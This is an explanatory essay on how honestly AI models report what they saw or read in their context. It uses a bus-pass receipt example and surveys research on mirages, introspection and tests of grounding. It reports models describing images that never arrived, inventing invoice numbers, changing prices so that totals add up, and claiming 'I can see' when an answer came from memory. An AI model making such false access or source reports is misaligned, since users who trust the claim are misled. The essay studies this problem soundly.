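# How honestly AI models report what they saw or read in their own context

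## What a model receives and what it can say about it

When language models answer questions about material that people give them, such as a contract, a chest X-ray or a folder of files, they often use phrases like "the document says" or "the image shows". Such a phrase describes the material, but it also implies that the material reached the model and that the answer came from it. These implications can be false even when the description is right. A *perceptual report* is a model's statement about what it saw or read in its *context*, which is all the instructions, conversation, documents, images and tool results that users, developers and software supply to it for one response.

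False reports of this kind do the most harm when nobody checks the original. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model could suggest melanoma based on a skin picture that failed to upload. A lawyer may rely on a clause that the model reworded while copying, and an agent (a model that acts through software tools) may do an hour of work based on a file it never opened.

Suppose a user photographs the receipt for a monthly bus pass and asks a model for the total on "this receipt for my bus pass". The paper receipt shows 47.10. The model replies, "I can see on your receipt that the total is 47.10." The model could have arrived at that reply in several ways, and telling them apart requires knowing something about what it received and how it produced the words.

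### Tokens and image embeddings

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the typed question into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. They come from a finite vocabulary, as Vo (2026) explains in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on models that combine vision and language. The model in *GroundAnything* (2026), which locates objects in pictures, builds on a vocabulary of 151,669 entries. The model stores a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each entry, and its later computations use these embeddings, not the letters.

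A *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and produces text, must convert the photo to the same form. In the common design that Vo describes, a component called the vision encoder cuts the image into square patches of, say, 16 × 16 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch has 768 numbers, which the encoder multiplies by a learned matrix to get one embedding per patch. Further layers then mix information between patches, so that the embedding for the patch with "47" also reflects the word "Total" beside it. Finally, a projector converts the results to the same length as the language model's own embeddings.

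*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, processes images. Its encoder divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches. It then averages neighbouring patches to produce a 16 × 16 grid. The language model therefore receives 256 embeddings for the whole image, each covering an area of 56 × 56 pixels. In a photo of a long receipt, that area can hold several characters of small print.

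*Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), which presents a model for parsing documents, states that the image embeddings enter the language model "as ordinary input embeddings". *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an arrangement in which they form one sequence with the text, with the image before the question. Each text embedding corresponds to an entry in the vocabulary, but an image embedding can take any value and has no matching entry that a person could read.

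Software may also alter the photo before it reaches the encoder. According to OpenAI's developer guide, GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 2,500 patches of 32 × 32 pixels at the "high" detail setting, so the system shrinks a 2048 × 2048 image to 1600 × 1600. Anthropic's documentation describes similar resizing for its Claude models. The OpenAI guide adds that the model does not process original file names or metadata. If a model states when a photo was taken, the date must therefore come from the picture itself or accompanying text, or have no basis in the input.

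When an image upload fails, the model's input sequence lacks the image embeddings. Many vocabularies, including the one behind *GroundAnything*, have special tokens that mark where an image begins and ends, but the sequence has no token to show that an expected image is missing unless the surrounding software adds one.

### Attention and the KV cache

The language model passes the sequence through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called *attention* lets every position draw on the positions before it. The model computes three vectors for each position: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, it compares that position's query with the key of every position *j* up to *i*, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

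weight(*i*, *j*) = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ≤ᵢ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the key vectors. The model then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. A rule called the causal mask sets the weight of all later positions to zero, so information flows only forwards.

Keys and values for earlier tokens do not change as the answer grows, so the model stores them in the *KV cache* and reads them again for each new token. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context or Knowledge* that the same question tokens have different cached states depending on the document before them. The bus-pass photo can therefore affect the reply in two ways. When the model generates the token for "47", it may use the photo's cache entries directly, or it may use the question's entries, which already contain some information from the photo.

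### Knowledge stored in the weights

A model's *parametric knowledge* competes with the context. It is the information stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of code generation, splits the prompt into a context *c* and a query *q*, and defines the parametric answer as the model's response to *q* alone. A *prior* is broader and covers whatever the model would expect or answer without the input in question. In the receipt example, the prior includes anything that the user's words "bus pass" suggest about the price.

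Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore supplied context when it conflicts with what they learned in training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters with prompts that asserted something false, for example that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. On average the models gave the memorised capital 30% of the time, and larger models did so more often. Individual models' answers also depended on the wording. Changing only a plain question to a sentence opening with "Of course" shifted the share of memorised answers in Qwen3-14B by 95 percentage points.

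The same conflict arises with images. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) scrambled the inner letters of some words on otherwise ordinary, legible pages and asked 15 systems to copy the text exactly, so "prbolem" should have stayed "prbolem". The document-reading model olmOCR-2-7B restored 58.63% of the scrambled English words to their normal spelling, and the general-purpose Qwen3.5-4B restored 27.35%. Traditional character-recognition programs restored none, and neither did Gemini-3-Flash, so a vision-language model can avoid this error. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) tested models on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic and found that similar errors can differ in how much they depend on the image, so an error alone does not show how it arose.

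### Why "I see" is no evidence of seeing

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. Vo gives the standard formula, in which the probability of a text is a product of next-token probabilities:

p(t₁, …, tₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

With an image present, each factor also depends on the image embeddings *v* and becomes p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, *v*). At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, the software picks one, and that token joins the context for the next step. The words "I can see on your receipt" are a likely way to begin an answer to a question about a receipt, with or without *v*. The procedure generates them like any other words, without checking that image embeddings exist or that the embeddings have any influence on the number that follows.

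Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether a model rechecks an image when its reasoning includes a line about doing so. They let a model reason about one image, then replaced the image with a near-identical one that had a different correct answer, and added a line such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning. A model that did check should have changed to the new answer. The largest model they tested, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B, answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it got the second image from the start, but 34.1% after the swap. When the user asked it to look again in a new turn, accuracy rose to 85.4%. The model could evidently read the second image, but the added line did not make it do so.

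Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, tested ten open-weight models using a *prefill*, text that someone else places in the model's turn as though the model had written it. They began the models' reasoning with one false statement about the picture, such as a wrong colour for a wall. With photographs of everyday scenes, the models still answered correctly an average of 49.8% of the time on questions they otherwise got right. After a neutral opening sentence, they kept 94.3% of their correct answers. Adding "Looking at the image" before the false statement lowered accuracy further for all ten models.

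In both experiments the researchers wrote the crucial sentence, so the results do not measure how often a model writes "I see" on its own without drawing on the image. Models do use images. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found that accuracy on three sets of visual questions fell to near chance when they removed the image. But on one of the three, which asks whether a given object is in the picture, deleting 75% of the image tokens lowered the accuracy of two models by only about 3%. A model may therefore depend on the image for the general scene and still take a detail from its prior.

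### The receipt in three cases

In case A the photo arrives and the model reads the total from it.

In case B the model receives the photo but gives the total it expected. If its training data predate a fare increase, it may answer 45.00, the old price of the pass. Models make similar errors with real receipts. In *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built a test from 10,656 real receipts and found that models, Gemini-3-Pro in particular, sometimes changed the price of an item to make the items add up to the total. When a receipt had no invoice number, Gemini-3-Pro often made up a plausible one.

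In case C the upload failed, so the model has only the typed question. It answers as if it had the photo. Asadi and colleagues call this behaviour a mirage.

The reply can have the same wording in all three cases, except perhaps for the figure. It makes three separate claims. The *content report* is the claim about the input itself, that the receipt shows a total of 47.10. The *access report* is the implied claim that the photo was there and that the model processed it. The *source report* is the claim that the figure came from the photo and not from the model's own knowledge. The phrase "I can see on your receipt" expresses both the access report and the source report.

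Cases B and C each have two versions because a guess can happen to be correct. A model whose training data include the new fare will answer 47.10 without reading anything.

| Case | What happened | Total given | Content report | Access report | Source report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Photo present, total read from it | 47.10 | True | True | True |
| B, wrong guess | Photo present, total from the prior | 45.00 | False | True | False |
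| B, lucky guess | Photo present, total from the prior | 47.10 | True | True | False |
| C, wrong guess | Upload failed, total from the prior | 45.00 | False | False | False |
| C, lucky guess | Upload failed, total from the prior | 47.10 | True | False | False |

In case C there is no photo for the content report to describe, so its entry in the table shows whether it matches the paper receipt in the user's hand. In case B the access report counts as true only in the sense that the model turned the photo into embeddings that later tokens could draw on. The source report covers whether the figure depended on those embeddings. If the receipt had shown 52.30, the reply would have changed in case A but not in case B.

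An ordinary misreading fits none of these rows. *LinguDistill* (2026) describes a model that gave the total of a receipt as 13.40, a subtotal from another row of the receipt, instead of 14.20. In that case the content report is false, but the access and source reports are true.

A user who checks the figure against the paper will catch the two wrong guesses but miss the two lucky ones. The same problem occurs with text. Afendulev and colleagues asked models for the capital of France, once after a document that named Paris and once after a sentence about melting snow. The models answered "Paris" both times, but the text they were given supported that answer only in the first run.

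In case C, the model could give its lucky figure truthfully by replying that no photo arrived and that, as far as it knows, a monthly pass costs 47.10. Whether a photo arrived is a fact about the context. In case B, the photo is there and the figure is right, but to reply truthfully the model would have to report that the figure did not come from the photo. That is a fact about the model's own computation. Researchers call it introspection when a model reports such a fact because of the internal state itself, without inferring it from outward evidence.

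## Why "the document says" is partly a claim about the model itself

The idea that "the receipt says 47.10" is about the model as well as the receipt rests on a short argument:

1. "The document says X", given as an answer, implies that the speaker got X by reading the document.
2. Whether the answer came from reading is a fact about the speaker's processing.
3. The statement is therefore partly a report on the speaker's own processing, and it can be false while X is true.

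The lucky guesses about the bus pass are the clearest examples of the last point, because the model's report of the content is true but its report of the source is false.

### What the phrase implies

Taken literally, "the document says X" is only about the document, but in some situations it also implies that the speaker has read X there. People say from memory that the US Constitution requires a president to be at least 35, and nobody assumes they have just looked it up. The implication arises when one person hands over a document and asks what is in it. The user with the bus pass asked about "this receipt", so anyone who answers only "the receipt says 47.10" lets the user believe they read the figure there. A speaker who was going by the usual fare could remove that implication by saying so.

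"I can see on your receipt" is harder to take back. *Knowing What I See* (Byrne, 2012), a philosophical paper on how people know what they see, points out that "I see a hawk" in its everyday sense entails that there is a hawk to be seen. In that sense, a model can't see a total on a receipt it never received.

"The document says" is partly a claim about the model even if, as a second objection holds, the phrase is a convention. A model may well write "the image shows" because answers to questions about images usually start that way, just as letters open with "Dear" whatever the writer feels. But readers learn nothing from "Dear" because they know that writers use it for everybody. "The receipt says" would be equally uninformative only if users expected models to write it whether or not they had read anything. Users who expected that would have to check every figure against the receipt, and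 would have little reason to ask the model.

The second premise is easier to defend. An engineer with access to the logs can tell whether the photo arrived, but the logs do not show whether the figure 47.10 depended on it. To find out, the engineer would have to run the model again with a different total on the receipt, or examine its internal activations. A *grounded answer* is one that depends causally on the relevant part of the input, so that changing that part would change the answer. Whether an answer is grounded is a fact about the computation that produced it.

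This does not mean that a speaker must examine that computation to report on it truthfully. Some philosophers hold that people learn many facts about their own minds without looking inward, and this view is the most serious challenge to the argument.

### Answering by looking at the world

The philosopher Gareth Evans described the method in 1982, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) quotes. A person asked "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" considers armies and alliances, just as they would if asked "Will there be a third world war?" Philosophers call this *transparency*, because the person looks through the belief to the part of the world it concerns. Evans also applied it to perception. A person asked "Do you see a tree?" looks for the tree. If a model can do the same with a receipt, it may be able to say truthfully that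 it sees a total, even if it has no information about its own processing.

Byrne defends this view and writes the method as a rule: if there is a hawk over there, believe that you see a hawk. The philosopher Fred Dretske had objected to such rules because hawks often sit on fence posts with nobody watching, so the presence of a hawk is poor evidence that anyone sees it. Byrne replies with a simpler rule: if *p*, believe that you know that *p*. The fact that *p* is also poor evidence that a particular person knows it. But a person can follow this rule only by recognising that *p* is the case, so whoever follows it ends up with a true belief, and Byrne therefore calls such a rule self-verifying.

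The hawk rule lacks this property, because a person can know about a hawk from its scream or from a friend. Byrne calls this the amodal problem, meaning that a person cannot tell from a piece of information which sense it came from. He solves it by restricting the rule to the detailed facts about colour, shape, shading and texture that people in practice get only through vision. Someone who has such facts about the hawk is, in all ordinary situations, seeing it.

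The transparency reply works for content reports. To report a total of 47.10, a model needs only to process the receipt, and introspection would not improve the answer. When the photo is present and the model reads it, the model could even put "I can see" before whatever it read, and its access and source reports would also be true.

Source reports are different because the amodal problem returns and Byrne's solution does not apply. The digits "47.10" are the same whether the model took them from the image embeddings or from its parametric knowledge of fares, and a model can arrive at a price without a photo. Finer details might help, since information about a crease through the last digit would be hard to get from anywhere but the photo. But a user who sees only the text cannot rely on such details, because models also invent plausible ones, as Gemini-3-Pro did with missing invoice numbers.

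Evans's own instructions have a version of the same difficulty. He wrote that to report how things look, a person should judge the scene "excluding any knowledge he has of an extraneous kind". Byrne objects that "extraneous" cannot simply mean "known other than by current vision", because the instruction would then be circular. The person would already have to know which information came from vision in order to follow it. Similarly, a model with the receipt in its context would have to set aside what it knows about bus fares. To do that, it would have to tell this knowledge apart from what it read, which is the question a source report answers.

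The method also has trouble when the upload has failed. Byrne notes that it does not apply where a person has no opinion. Someone with no idea whether a hawk is nearby can easily know that they do not know, but they do not learn this by looking at the fence post. A model without the photo is in a worse position, because its prior still supplies a figure. Its context also has no blank picture where the receipt should be, only words suggesting that a receipt is there.

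An outward check could still produce a true access report here if the model checked its context for an image rather than a total. But the user asked about the total, not whether there was an image, and a model can answer without checking for one.

The conclusion should therefore be narrower. A model can report content correctly by reading, and report access correctly by checking what is in its context. A source report is about which of several possible causes produced the answer, and rereading the receipt will not settle that when it matches what the model would have guessed without it.

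### What counts as introspection

If looking at the document is not enough for a model to report reliably what it says, the model also seems to need introspection, but researchers disagree about what that means in a language model. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects when it correctly describes its own inner workings and those workings helped cause the description.

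Comșa and Shanahan apply the definition to two examples from Google's Gemini models. In the first, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described a creative process that included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They conclude that the model was most likely imitating the many human descriptions of writing in its training data, so the report does not meet their definition. A model that writes "I can see on your receipt" could likewise be imitating human writing.

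The second example concerns *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Software outside the model sets it, and the model has no direct access to its value. When run at a low temperature, Gemini estimated that its temperature was "relatively low" because its recent responses had been consistent and focused. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection, since the temperature affected the text on which Gemini based its estimate.

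Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is too broad. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report whether they have a fever, but anyone else could read the same thermometer. On their stricter definition, introspection must give a system information about its internal states more reliably than any method available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less.

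They then tested four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families on the temperature task. All four nearly always called their temperature high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a "factual" one, whatever the real setting. The models also judged the temperature behind their own sentences no better than that behind other models' sentences, and did no better than chance on either. The models seem to have judged the style of the text, as an outsider would.

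In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets out four criteria and uses them in experiments that altered the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. The criteria can also be applied to a source report such as "I took 47.10 from the photo".

| Criterion | What it requires | How the source report could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description of the internal state is true. | The figure came from the prior. |
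| Grounding | The description depends causally on the state and would change with it. | The model writes the same words whenever a user mentions a receipt. |
| Internality | The influence runs inside the model and not through text it has already written. | The model rereads its own "I can see" and infers that it must have looked. |
| Metacognitive representation | The model internally registers the fact about its state before or while it reports it. | Reading the photo triggers the words "from the photo" directly, and nothing in the model represents the photo as the source. |

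An answer is grounded if it depends on the input, while a self-report meets Lindsey's "grounding" criterion if it depends on the internal state it describes. A model can meet the first condition without the second, even when everything it writes is true. For example, it may read 47.10 from the photo and add "I can see on your receipt" out of habit. The figure is grounded and the source report is accurate, but the model would have added the same phrase after guessing the figure.

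The temperature estimate fails the internality criterion because Gemini inferred it from its own text. The fourth criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey says his experiments give only indirect evidence for it.

### Comparing a model with an outside observer

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea of privileged access into an experiment. By its definition, a model M1 knows a fact by introspection if M1 reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. In practice, Binder and colleagues gave M2 examples of M1's behaviour and assumed that these were roughly as useful as the full training data.

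The facts were about what M1 would do in hypothetical situations. In a typical question, the researchers gave the model a prompt and asked what the second character of its answer would be. They trained M1 on facts about its own behaviour, trained M2 on the same facts about M1, and tested both on kinds of prompts that neither had seen in training. When M1 was Llama-3-70B and M2 was GPT-4o, M1's predictions of its own behaviour were 17 percentage points more accurate than M2's. But without the training, models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer, and even trained models struggled to predict properties of longer outputs such as stories.

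Binder and colleagues suggest that M1 may internally work out its answer to the hypothetical prompt and then read the property off that answer. A model that could do this for the typed question alone could use the result to report where its actual answer came from. If it would have answered 45.00 without the photo but gives 47.10 with it, the photo changed the answer. The comparison is less informative if both answers are 47.10, because the model might have read the figure in the photo or ignored the photo.

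Later results have been less favourable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran the same kind of comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training each to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour and the other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models described themselves consistently when asked repeatedly, but each description fitted other models about as well as the model that gave it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

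Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested whether models can report conflicts between what they have memorised and what the context says. They measured how strongly a model's activations favoured a memorised fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, and how strongly they favoured a contradictory claim in the context, such as Rome. They then gave the model some labelled examples and asked it to predict each strength on a three-level scale. The models had some success, which looked like knowledge of their own internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tried the same task with simple classifiers that received only the initial embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". For the memorised fact, the better classifier reached 50% accuracy on the Llama-3-70B task, compared with 46% for the model itself, and 57% on the Gemma-3-27B task, compared with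 48% for that model. The models could therefore have succeeded without any access to their internal states. Singh and colleagues suspect that the answers can be predicted from simple properties of the names, such as how common they are.

The same reasoning applies to the bus pass. An outsider who sees only the question and the reply might guess that an odd figure like 47.10 came from a receipt and that a round one like 45.00 came from memory. If a model's reports about its sources are no more accurate than such guesses, they may often be true, but the user could have guessed just as well without them.

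Singh and colleagues add that privileged access is not sufficient either. They describe a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity exceeds a threshold. Its report would be correct because of something inside the system, but the program would not represent its own states in any richer sense. They think introspection in the strong sense requires such a representation, much as Lindsey's fourth criterion does. That requirement matters when asking what kind of minds models have, if any. But a user who wants to know whether the figure came from the receipt needs only a dependable link between the model's use of the photo and the words "I read it on your receipt", even if that link is as mechanical as the threshold program.

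### When people sincerely get it wrong

People also give false accounts of where their answers came from. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed psychological experiments and concluded that people may have little or no direct introspective access to their higher-order cognitive processes. In one study, people chose among identical pairs of stockings. A pair's position influenced their choice, but they attributed the choice to quality. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this situation name whatever cause seems plausible. A model could likewise produce "the figure comes from your receipt" because a receipt is a plausible source for a total.

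Lederman and Mahowald (2026) draw this comparison in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* for two large open-weight models. The models sometimes detected that researchers had altered their activations, but they often named the wrong concept, most commonly "apple".

The scope of the human findings is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilson later accepted that people have privileged access to the causes of their responses when those causes are conscious. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study because they are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

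Choice blindness is a cleaner example, because the experimenters know what the person chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials they secretly swapped the pictures and asked people why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Participants often failed to notice and gave reasons anyway. The British Psychological Society reports that these explanations did not differ from ordinary ones in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. Interviews afterwards indicated that participants had not simply been afraid to mention that something was odd. People can therefore sincerely give a detailed, confident explanation of a choice that cites things that played no part in it.

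The closest human counterpart to a mirage is Anton's syndrome, in which blind people deny that they are blind. Byrne cites a case in which the patient still had visual imagery and apparently mistook it for sight, which may explain the denial. He also discusses a single reported case of the reverse. Doctors had diagnosed a man as blind after a stroke and later found that he could still see in part of his visual field. The man denied it, and at one point reasoned that he must be able to see something because the examiners had told him so. Byrne treats the case with caution because the man's remaining sight was poor and he had mild language and memory problems, but it still shows what an access report based on outside evidence looks like.

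The comparison with models has limits. Anton's syndrome results from brain damage, whereas a model can describe a missing photo while working as its developers built it. People without such damage can normally tell whether they are seeing something, but researchers have to test whether models can.

It is also harder to tell whether a model's explanation is sincere than whether a person's is. There is good reason to think that participants in a choice-blindness experiment believe their explanations of their choices, and an interviewer can look for signs that they don't. A model's training data contain countless sentences in which people describe what they see and how they reached a conclusion, so the model can produce such sentences by imitation. If we ask it whether it really looked, its answer could be imitation too.

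Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because researchers can rerun a model on the same context with only the total on the receipt changed and check whether its answer changes to match. A human participant who has learned that the photographs were swapped can't be tested again as if they didn't know.

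## Telling a grounded answer from a guess based on prior knowledge

An answer is grounded if it depends causally on the relevant part of the input. A single reply can't show this, so researchers change the input and run the model again. They often compare the probabilities of the possible answers as well as the answers themselves, because a change can make an answer much less likely even when the model still gives it.

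### Three runs of the same question

Let P(*a* | *q*, *x*) be the probability that a model gives answer *a* to question *q* about input *x*. The test compares these probabilities under three conditions:

1. The input is intact.
2. The input is missing, so the model has only the question. This run measures the prior.
3. The input differs in the one detail that matters, so that another answer is correct.

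Suppose a user uploads a drawing of a dog with five legs and asks, "How many legs does this dog have?" For the third run, a researcher erases only the fifth leg. The three models and the probabilities below are invented.

| Invented model | Intact: five legs | No drawing | Altered: four legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "five" 0.90, "four" 0.08 | "five" 0.02, "four" 0.93 | "five" 0.02, "four" 0.96 |
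| B | "five" 0.02, "four" 0.95 | "five" 0.02, "four" 0.93 | "five" 0.02, "four" 0.95 |
| C | "five" 0.39, "four" 0.58 | "five" 0.02, "four" 0.93 | "five" 0.02, "four" 0.96 |

Model A's most likely answer changes with the number of legs in the drawing, so its answer is grounded. Model B would answer "four" whatever the drawing showed, so its answer comes from prior knowledge. Model C also favours "four" every time, but adding a fifth leg raises its probability of "five" from 0.02 to 0.39, which a researcher who compared only the answers would miss.

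A useful measure here is the *margin*, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two candidate answers:

margin(*x*) = ln [P("five" | *q*, *x*) / P("four" | *q*, *x*)]

A positive margin means the model favours "five". Adding the fifth leg raises the margin by 6.3 for Model A, 3.5 for Model C and 0 for Model B. Model C's margin ends at −0.4, slightly too low to change its answer.

Removing the drawing shows what the model expects, but it also removes all the other information in the drawing. If the user had asked about "this animal", a model without the drawing would not know it was a dog, and that alone might change its answer. Erasing one leg avoids this problem. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, combine the two methods. They collected images that contradict an expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They counted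 an image for a given model only if that model preferred the expected answer without seeing the image.

### When the input and the prior agree

When a photo shows a dog with four legs or a receipt shows the usual price, a model's correct answer can have two causes, the input and the model's prior knowledge. Either would be enough on its own, which philosophers call *overdetermination*. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) points out that neither cause is then a "but-for" cause, one without which the outcome would not have happened. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that researchers who study neural networks by disabling one component at a time will systematically miss causes of this kind.

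The bus-pass receipt raises the same problem if the model remembers the fare of 47.10, because it would give the same answer without the photo. If someone changes the printed total and the model's answer changes to match, the model was using the photo, even though it would have given the original figure from memory. Its claim "I read it on your receipt" is then true, but it would be false to add that it could not have known the fare otherwise.

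This reasoning assumes that the model treats the ordinary receipt and the altered one the same way. It would fail for a model that read totals closely only when something looked odd. Vankadaru and DuTell found evidence for the assumption. In nine models, information from the image reached the position where the model produces its answer at about the same depth in the network whether or not the image contradicted the prior. When they disabled the 20 attention heads (separate attention operations within the layers) that contributed most to the image-supported answer, the margin fell by a comparable amount in both situations.

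### Answers that depend only on the general scene

An image can influence an answer even if the relevant detail does not. A model that recognises a dog in a drawing and answers "four legs" from prior knowledge is using the drawing, since a spider would have led to a different number. But it is not using the legs in the drawing. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, found that this recognition comes from the picture rather than the wording. When they replaced names such as "parrot" in their questions with "animal", the models gave the usual number of body parts about as often as before.

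Lan and colleagues studied such coarse use of images in *Seeing without Looking*. Accuracy fell only slightly when they deleted most of the image tokens, but the remaining tokens may still have carried traces of the missing patches. The researchers therefore edited the images themselves and asked about objects that were present in the originals. The largest model, Qwen3-VL-32B, said "yes" to 96% of these questions with the original images, 90% after they blacked out the exact shape of the object, and 74% after they blacked out the whole rectangle around it.

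A model could reasonably infer a blacked-out object from its silhouette, so replacing the object with an unrelated one is a harder test. After the replacement, the correct answer was always "no", yet six models still said "yes" to between 27% and 63% of the questions. The margin between "yes" and "no" shrank in all these tests, but often not by enough to change the answer, as with Model C.

When black pixels cover the object, the model cannot see it, so the answer must be based on the surroundings. The replacement test is harder to interpret because the model may have failed to register the new object, or may have registered it but given more weight to the scene. Lan and colleagues also found that embeddings from different parts of an image become more alike in the deeper layers of the vision encoder. This would suggest that the model failed to register the object, but they offer it only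 as a possible explanation.

Blurring images gives similar results. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested models at seven increasing levels of blur, the last of which made the outlines of objects indistinguishable. On one set of questions about which objects are present, about half the answers stayed the same throughout, and more than 90% of those were correct. Random yes-or-no guessing would reproduce the original answer at all seven levels less than 1% of the time. An unchanged answer can still be justified if enough evidence survives the blur, such as patches of colour, but a high score on such a test does not show that the model used the relevant visual details.

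### Whether models fail to perceive a detail or overrule it

A model that gives the expected answer about an unusual image may have failed to perceive the unusual detail, or it may have perceived it and still answered from prior knowledge. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models on altered images of familiar things, including animals with an extra leg, flags with an extra stripe and chessboards with a missing piece. The models answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were what common knowledge would suggest. Accuracy on animals' legs was 2.12%. Removing the background raised overall accuracy to 38.14%, so the models could extract more from these images than their first answers showed.

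Vo and colleagues tested whether vision encoders detect the extra leg by using *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a property off a model's internal activations. The probes identified the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy, which suggests that the encoder captures the leg and the language model later disregards it. But the five models in the main test are proprietary, with no public access to their activations, so Vo and colleagues must have run the probes on other models.

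Later work on open models strengthens the case. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that two Qwen2.5-VL models got none of the altered animals right but scored close to 100% on animals in a companion counting test without the misleading expectation, so they could evidently count. Zhou and colleagues trained probes on every layer of the language-model part of both models. When the final answer was the familiar number, a reliable probe at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above one half in 49.8% of cases for the smaller model and 62.5% for the larger one, but later layers then favoured the familiar number.

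A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Zhou and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations would change the answer. They ran the smaller model on an ordinary image and replaced its activations at the last position of the prompt, one layer at a time, with those from the altered image. Replacing them in the early and middle layers hardly affected the answer. Replacing them in the final layer raised the margin in favour of the altered count by an average of 0.30, which multiplies the odds by only about 1.35. The extra leg had some influence on the output, but far too little to outweigh the prior. Where no probe found the true count, the model may not have perceived it.

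How clearly a model represents a detail in an image does not seem to determine whether its answer follows the image or its prior knowledge. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) measured how far the internal representations of ordinary and altered images differed in seven models. Across 3,451 model-image pairs, this difference was barely better than chance at predicting whether the model would follow the image (0.528, where 0.5 is chance).

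Newer models still make these errors. Alzahrani and colleagues tested whether models could count small numbers of clearly visible parts in 554 ordinary images and in altered versions of them. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models gave the usual number in 77% of their errors on altered images, whereas an inability to count would have produced more varied mistakes. They gave the usual number in about two thirds of all their answers when a part was missing, and in 22% to 36% when the image had extra parts.

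Strengthening the models' attention to the parts they had to count raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. This added no information, so the models must already have had some evidence they were not using. But the gain was small, so failures of perception may also explain some of the errors.

How often models answer from prior knowledge also depends on the subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 gave the answer expected from prior knowledge to 84.5% of counting questions about altered images, but to only 14.5% of questions about altered industrial images. In *SABRE*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models on new questions of this kind. The models scored between 17.8% and 31.3%, but the researchers had kept only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong, so the scores show that such failures are still easy to find but don't measure how common they are.

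### Asking a model what it perceived

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, using captions with a missing word. One photo shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball on a beach, with the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach." From the text alone, a model may predict "volleyball". They first asked the model whether soccer was being played in the picture, then who was playing which game. Finally, they asked about false pairings, such as whether the women were playing volleyball.

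When Gemma 3 4B received the photo but kept the wrong guess it had made from the text alone, it passed the first check 92.9% of the time and the second 87.5%, but the third only 16.1%. When it corrected the guess, it passed the third check 59.8% of the time.

The model passed the first two checks and failed the third, which required ruling out the alternative, but these results are weak evidence that it perceived the soccer game. The correct answer was "yes" in the first two checks and "no" in the third. Vision-language models tend to answer "yes", which is why Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes/no questions. A model with that tendency would produce the same results whatever it perceived.

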